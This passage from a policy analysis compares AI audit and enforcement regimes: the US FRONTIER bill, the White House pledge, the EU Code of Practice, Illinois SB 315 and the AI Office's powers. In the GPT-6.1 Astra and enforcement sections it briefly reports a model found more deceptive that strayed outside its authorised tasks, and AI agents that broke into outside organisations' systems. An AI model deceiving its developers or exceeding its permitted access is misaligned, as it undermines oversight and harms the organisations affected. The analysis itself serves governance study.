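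In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave the endorsement at a discussion with lawmakers.

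OpenAI may believe in audits, but the bill has another attraction for a large developer: it would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this clause targets. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but no state could go further if the federal audits proved weak. Federal audits would start up to a year after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027 and the ban on state rules applied immediately, Illinois would lose its audits before they began, and developers might not need a federal one until mid-2028.

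None of this looks imminent. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and does not appear to have moved since. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Congress remained at an impasse at the end of September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

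### The White House pledge

The administration has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball, its four points commit the companies to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, giving oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems, bringing in independent assessors, and having an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

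The pledge's signatories include at least one large developer, Meta, that has not signed the EU's Code. Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code but not the pledge.

At first the pledge had no dates. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as reported by Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it agreed deadlines with the six companies. Stan lists them from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

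- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The order is odd because the auditor may start a month before the company has standards to audit against. The auditor could spend January planning, or the company could ask it to help write the standards, and it would then later be auditing its own work. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has any findings, so the committee's first review would probably rely on the company's own account of itself.

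Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The December deadlines also don't cover repeating the audit or publishing the results. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, agree on a very small audit, and truthfully announce that it had met the deadline.

It is also unclear whether these audits will test adherence to a framework. The pledge concerns safety controls, and a company's controls may cover less than its framework does. An auditor might confirm that the invented developer has working filters and an alarm on its weight storage without checking whether the tests took place on schedule. The pledge is also very unlikely to excuse anyone from the Illinois audits, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if the federal rule requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

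### Who counts as an auditor?

The most detailed criticism of the pledge comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the commitment to outside assessment but objects that the pledge does not specify who is qualified to carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the pledge with assessments of very different quality.

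Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm for a narrow assessment and gets a favourable report. If the firm had helped design the controls, readers should doubt its objectivity. If the main risks were outside the scope, customers might mistake a limited finding for general approval. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent checks on the assessors' own quality. She also thinks that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

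Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if accreditation became the norm and kept out cheaper competitors, so her proposals on accreditation deserve some caution. But the gap is real, and her remedies for conflicts of interest would also bind firms like hers. Even the short Illinois rules, which bar financial interests and fees that depend on the result, would improve on a promise to hire "an external auditor".

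Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had partly answered this criticism before Desai's article appeared. He told reporters after the White House meeting that the pledge was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. That is a fair defence of a short document that six competitors had to agree on. It is less convincing for the December deadlines, which came four weeks after the article and could easily have included a definition.

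Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, rejects the voluntary approach and argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. On that view, a better definition of "auditor" would not make the pledge effective, because a company that disliked the definition could withdraw.

### The Code, Illinois and the pledge side by side

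Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed both the Code and the pledge, and the Illinois law will very probably cover them too. They might try to use one audit for several purposes. A firm hired for the pledge this December could also do the Illinois audits in 2028, and Illinois has no rule against this even if the firm helped design the controls. The same audit could inform the yearly self-assessment under the Code, but it could not replace the Code's independent model tests unless the auditor also qualified as an evaluator.

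| | EU Code | Illinois SB 315 | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is assessed? | Adherence to the framework and its adequacy; separately, each model's capabilities and safeguards | Compliance with the state's rules, including adherence to the framework | The company's safety controls |
| By whom? | The company assesses its framework and adherence; independent outsiders help test models, with exemptions | An outside auditor with no financial interest in the company | An external auditor, with no definition of who qualifies |
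| How often? | Adherence and adequacy at least yearly; model tests before release | Yearly from 2028 | No schedule; the company hires an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Who pays? | No rule on fees; in practice usually the company | The company, but the fee cannot depend on the result | Presumably the company, since it hires the auditor |
| Who sees the result? | The AI Office gets the Model Report and can ask for the self-assessment; the public gets a summary of the Model Report only in some cases | The public and state officials, with redactions | A board committee is to review compliance; no deadline for publishing anything |
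| Does it bind? | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No |

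## What follows when an assessment finds a failure

When an assessment finds a failure, the company may correct itself, a release may stop, the regulator may find out, and the public may find out. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company could repair a broken procedure and tell nobody, or publish an evaluator's bad result and release the model anyway. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats each one differently:

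| Effect | What the Code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects itself | Plan a remedy if a lapse could happen again; add safeguards and reassess if the risks are unacceptable | No deadline for carrying out the plan |
| A release stops | Go ahead only after judging the risks acceptable | The company makes that judgement |
| The regulator finds out | Send the AI Office the Model Report, with available outside reports, and report serious incidents | The company need not send its own adherence assessment unless asked |
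| The public finds out | Publish summaries of the framework and Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | No duty to publish breaches |

Under Measure 4.2, only an unacceptable risk stops a release. The invented developer must record its nine-day lapse under Rule 1 and plan how to avoid another, but it can still release the model if the late tests were reassuring. If its filters had blocked only 93% of the attack prompts, Rule 2 of its own framework would prohibit the release.

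### Nobody outside the company has a veto

No outside assessor can block a release under any version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required a provider to state any disagreement with an assessor. Under Measure 7.2 of the final text, the provider only has to state whether and how input from outside evaluators informed its decision. Under Measure 7.4, it also attaches any available reports from those evaluators.

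Suppose an evaluator easily gets past a developer's filters and therefore recommends delaying the launch. The developer could write that her input "informed our monitoring plans" and launch on schedule. If her report is attached, the AI Office can read the recommendation. But the developer has to attach the report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If their contract keeps it secret, the AI Office may see only the developer's version. The AI Office could still demand the report, and it would have reason to think one existed because the developer must explain why it chose her.

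A company can choose to give outsiders more power. Its framework must describe whether bodies such as governments influence its decisions to go ahead, and by what process. A company could promise never to release a model without an evaluator's approval, although it could later amend its commitments to remove that promise.

One argument against requiring such a veto is that evaluators make mistakes and could delay a safe model without bearing any of the consequences. But without a veto, only the developer can stop the release, and it profits from going ahead.

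### GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes withhold a model after it fails their own tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

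This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release even when competition is intense. It does not show how reliably they do so, because outsiders hear about cancelled releases but not about worrying results that a company explained away. Outsiders would also need the results for both models, and the pass marks applied to each, to tell whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or relaxed its standard.

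Cancelling a release may also leave much of the risk in place. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that cancels a release can let its own engineers keep using the model only if it has judged that use acceptable. Whether it is acceptable is a serious question for a model that strays outside its authorised tasks, because engineers may give it access to the company's code and computers.

### What the AI Office can do

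When a company does not correct itself, the AI Office can step in. Four articles of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes as they stood on 27 July 2026, set out the main powers:

- Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
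- Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to take corrective measures, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act this year, left them in place. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

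The Commission can fine a developer only for intentionally or negligently infringing the Act, failing to give the Commission proper information or access, or failing to take a measure it requested. A developer's breach of its own framework is not by itself grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the breach also violated a duty such as those in Article 55. It must, however, take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. In California and Illinois, by contrast, developers have a legal duty to follow their frameworks.

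Article 93 also has a gap, because its general power to ask for compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can ask for new safeguards only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A company that skipped a round of tests on a model that turned out to be harmless might therefore be fined but not ordered to fix its testing schedule.

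A structured dialogue can fill this gap. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The invented developer might offer to make its training software pause automatically at each trigger point. Once the Commission made that commitment binding, the developer could no longer change it on its own.

### The rules on evaluations and experts

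The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details of evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The regulation gives the AI Office much deeper access than outside evaluators normally get. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so the company cannot watch the tests and learn what the evaluators are looking for.

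When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This covers several of the cases that the Code's definition of independence misses, such as an evaluator with the same owner as the developer. However, these ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Act's scientific panel.

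These powers are better suited to testing a model than to checking a company's conduct. Neither the four articles nor the regulation mentions searching offices or interviewing staff. To find out that the invented developer ran its tests late, the AI Office would have to ask for the training log and the dated results. It would then depend on the developer to supply them honestly, though the developer could be fined for incomplete or misleading answers.

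In urgent cases, the regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the nearest thing to an outside veto. To use it, the Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because the four articles do not mention interim measures.

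The AI Office may not see the Model Report until release day or later. To block a release, it would therefore need an earlier warning, for example from an employee or from its regular talks with the company.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, but the Commission must normally impose the fine within ten years of the infringement's end. If the invented developer's lapse, which ended on 24 November 2025, infringed the Act, the Commission could fine the developer until November 2030. A request for information in June 2028 would extend this deadline to June 2033.

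### The first cases

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It also has limited staff for testing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July.

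The Commission took a harder tone after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to fix their problems and pointed out that the Commission can restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 14 October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found their voluntarily published documents insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the answers and could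 open formal proceedings that month. The Commission has not yet fined a provider of general-purpose models.

The companies may have a defence, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, development and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. According to Faisal, Commission officials reply that the exclusion no longer protects a company once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory.

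The exclusion looks weakest as a defence for models that were already on sale, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and is a better one for unreleased models. Whether it applies also matters for ordinary breaches of a framework. The invented developer's late tests took place before release and affected nobody outside the company, so even the officials' argument would not apply to them. If the exclusion covers such lapses, the Commission could not fine the developer for breaking Rule 1, although the Code would still commit it to following the rule.

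### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The EU's requests followed incidents that had already become public, not an assessment. The Code has its own procedure for such events. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
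- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. This analysis can show that a breach of the framework caused the incident. The second draft required reports "without undue delay" but did not specify a number of days.

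The attack on Hugging Face appears to fall under the five-day deadline. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 reported. Even if he is right, OpenAI may not have broken the Code, because it could have published the post before the five days were up. His complaint suggests, though, that the AI Office was not getting reports much earlier than the public learned of incidents.

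Incident reports are also a poor way to find breaches that cause no harm. Neither the invented developer's late tests nor its engineer's weekend laptop would lead to an incident report. The second draft encouraged companies to report near misses, but the final Code calls for data on them only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

An employee could report either breach. Mätzler notes that the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool and a general complaint tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies are unlikely to know about a late test, but they may notice that a model's safeguards do not work as its provider promised.

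The second draft had a separate commitment on whistleblowing for companies with more than 50 employees. It would have required them to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to it within three months. The final Code covers whistleblowing only in its examples of a healthy risk culture, such as reminding staff of the company's policy every year. This removes less protection than it appears to, because the duties came from an EU directive that applies anyway. But the directive protects people who report infringements of the Act, and a breach of a company's own framework may not be one. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an engineer employed in California.

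### Do assessments without binding consequences give false comfort?

A non-binding assessment can arguably be worse than none. A company that hires an evaluator can announce that outsiders have tested its model. Customers and legislators may take "tested" to mean "passed", even though the company was free to release the model whatever the evaluator found. Customers may then use the model more freely, and legislators may put off stricter laws.

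Whether that is true depends on how many faults companies fix because of assessments and how much more risk everyone else takes because they feel reassured. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a serious fault. Assessors find six of the faults and the companies choose to fix four, so six faulty models reach the market instead of ten. If reassured customers then use AI for twice as many sensitive tasks, exposure is the same as from 12 faulty models at the old level of use, and the assessments have made things worse. If use rises by only half, exposure is the same as from nine, and the assessments have helped.

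One reply is that companies often correct themselves without being forced. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained access to outside organisations. Faisal reports that Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations and notified the affected organisations. No regulator had ordered this. The example also shows that one company's disclosure can lead another to find its own failures.

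Another reply is that a finding can have legal consequences later. A company that releases a model after an evaluator has warned it in writing will find it hard to deny negligence, which is one of the grounds for an EU fine. The warning could also help someone who sues the company after an accident. Both uses depend on the records surviving. The Code requires companies to keep their descriptions of tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, which is as long as the normal time limit for imposing fines.

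The argument about reputation is less convincing, because customers cannot punish a company for a report they never see. And Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because they feared the regulator.

The worry about false comfort is therefore a good reason to make companies disclose what an assessor found and what they did about it, but a weaker reason to stop assessing. Without assessment, the four repaired models in the example would have stayed faulty.

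### When penalties backfire

Binding consequences can also do harm, because they strengthen a company's incentive to write vague or weak rules. The EU's approach reduces this incentive by fining companies for breaching the Act rather than for breaking their own promises.

The temptation to hide breaches is harder to remove. Suppose the invented developer expects a €10 million fine if it reports its late tests, and a 20% chance that the AI Office finds out if it stays silent. If the fine is the same either way, silence costs €2 million on average, €8 million less than reporting. Raising the fine to €50 million strengthens the temptation, because silence then saves €40 million on average. Cutting the fine for self-reported breaches to €1 million would make reporting cheaper than silence.

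The size of a penalty therefore matters less than how much it differs between companies that admit a breach and companies that hide one. EU law creates some of this difference. Misleading the Commission is a separate ground for a fine, and under the Code a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But Article 101 doesn't guarantee a lower fine for companies that report their own breaches, and a company that stays silent when nobody has asked hasn't given a misleading answer.

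Very low penalties may not deter companies. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, and a company might gain more than that by launching ahead of a rival. For a large developer, the threat of losing access to the EU market is probably a stronger deterrent. But the Commission will be reluctant to withdraw that access over a late test, so a modest fine with a large discount for honesty would be more credible for minor breaches.
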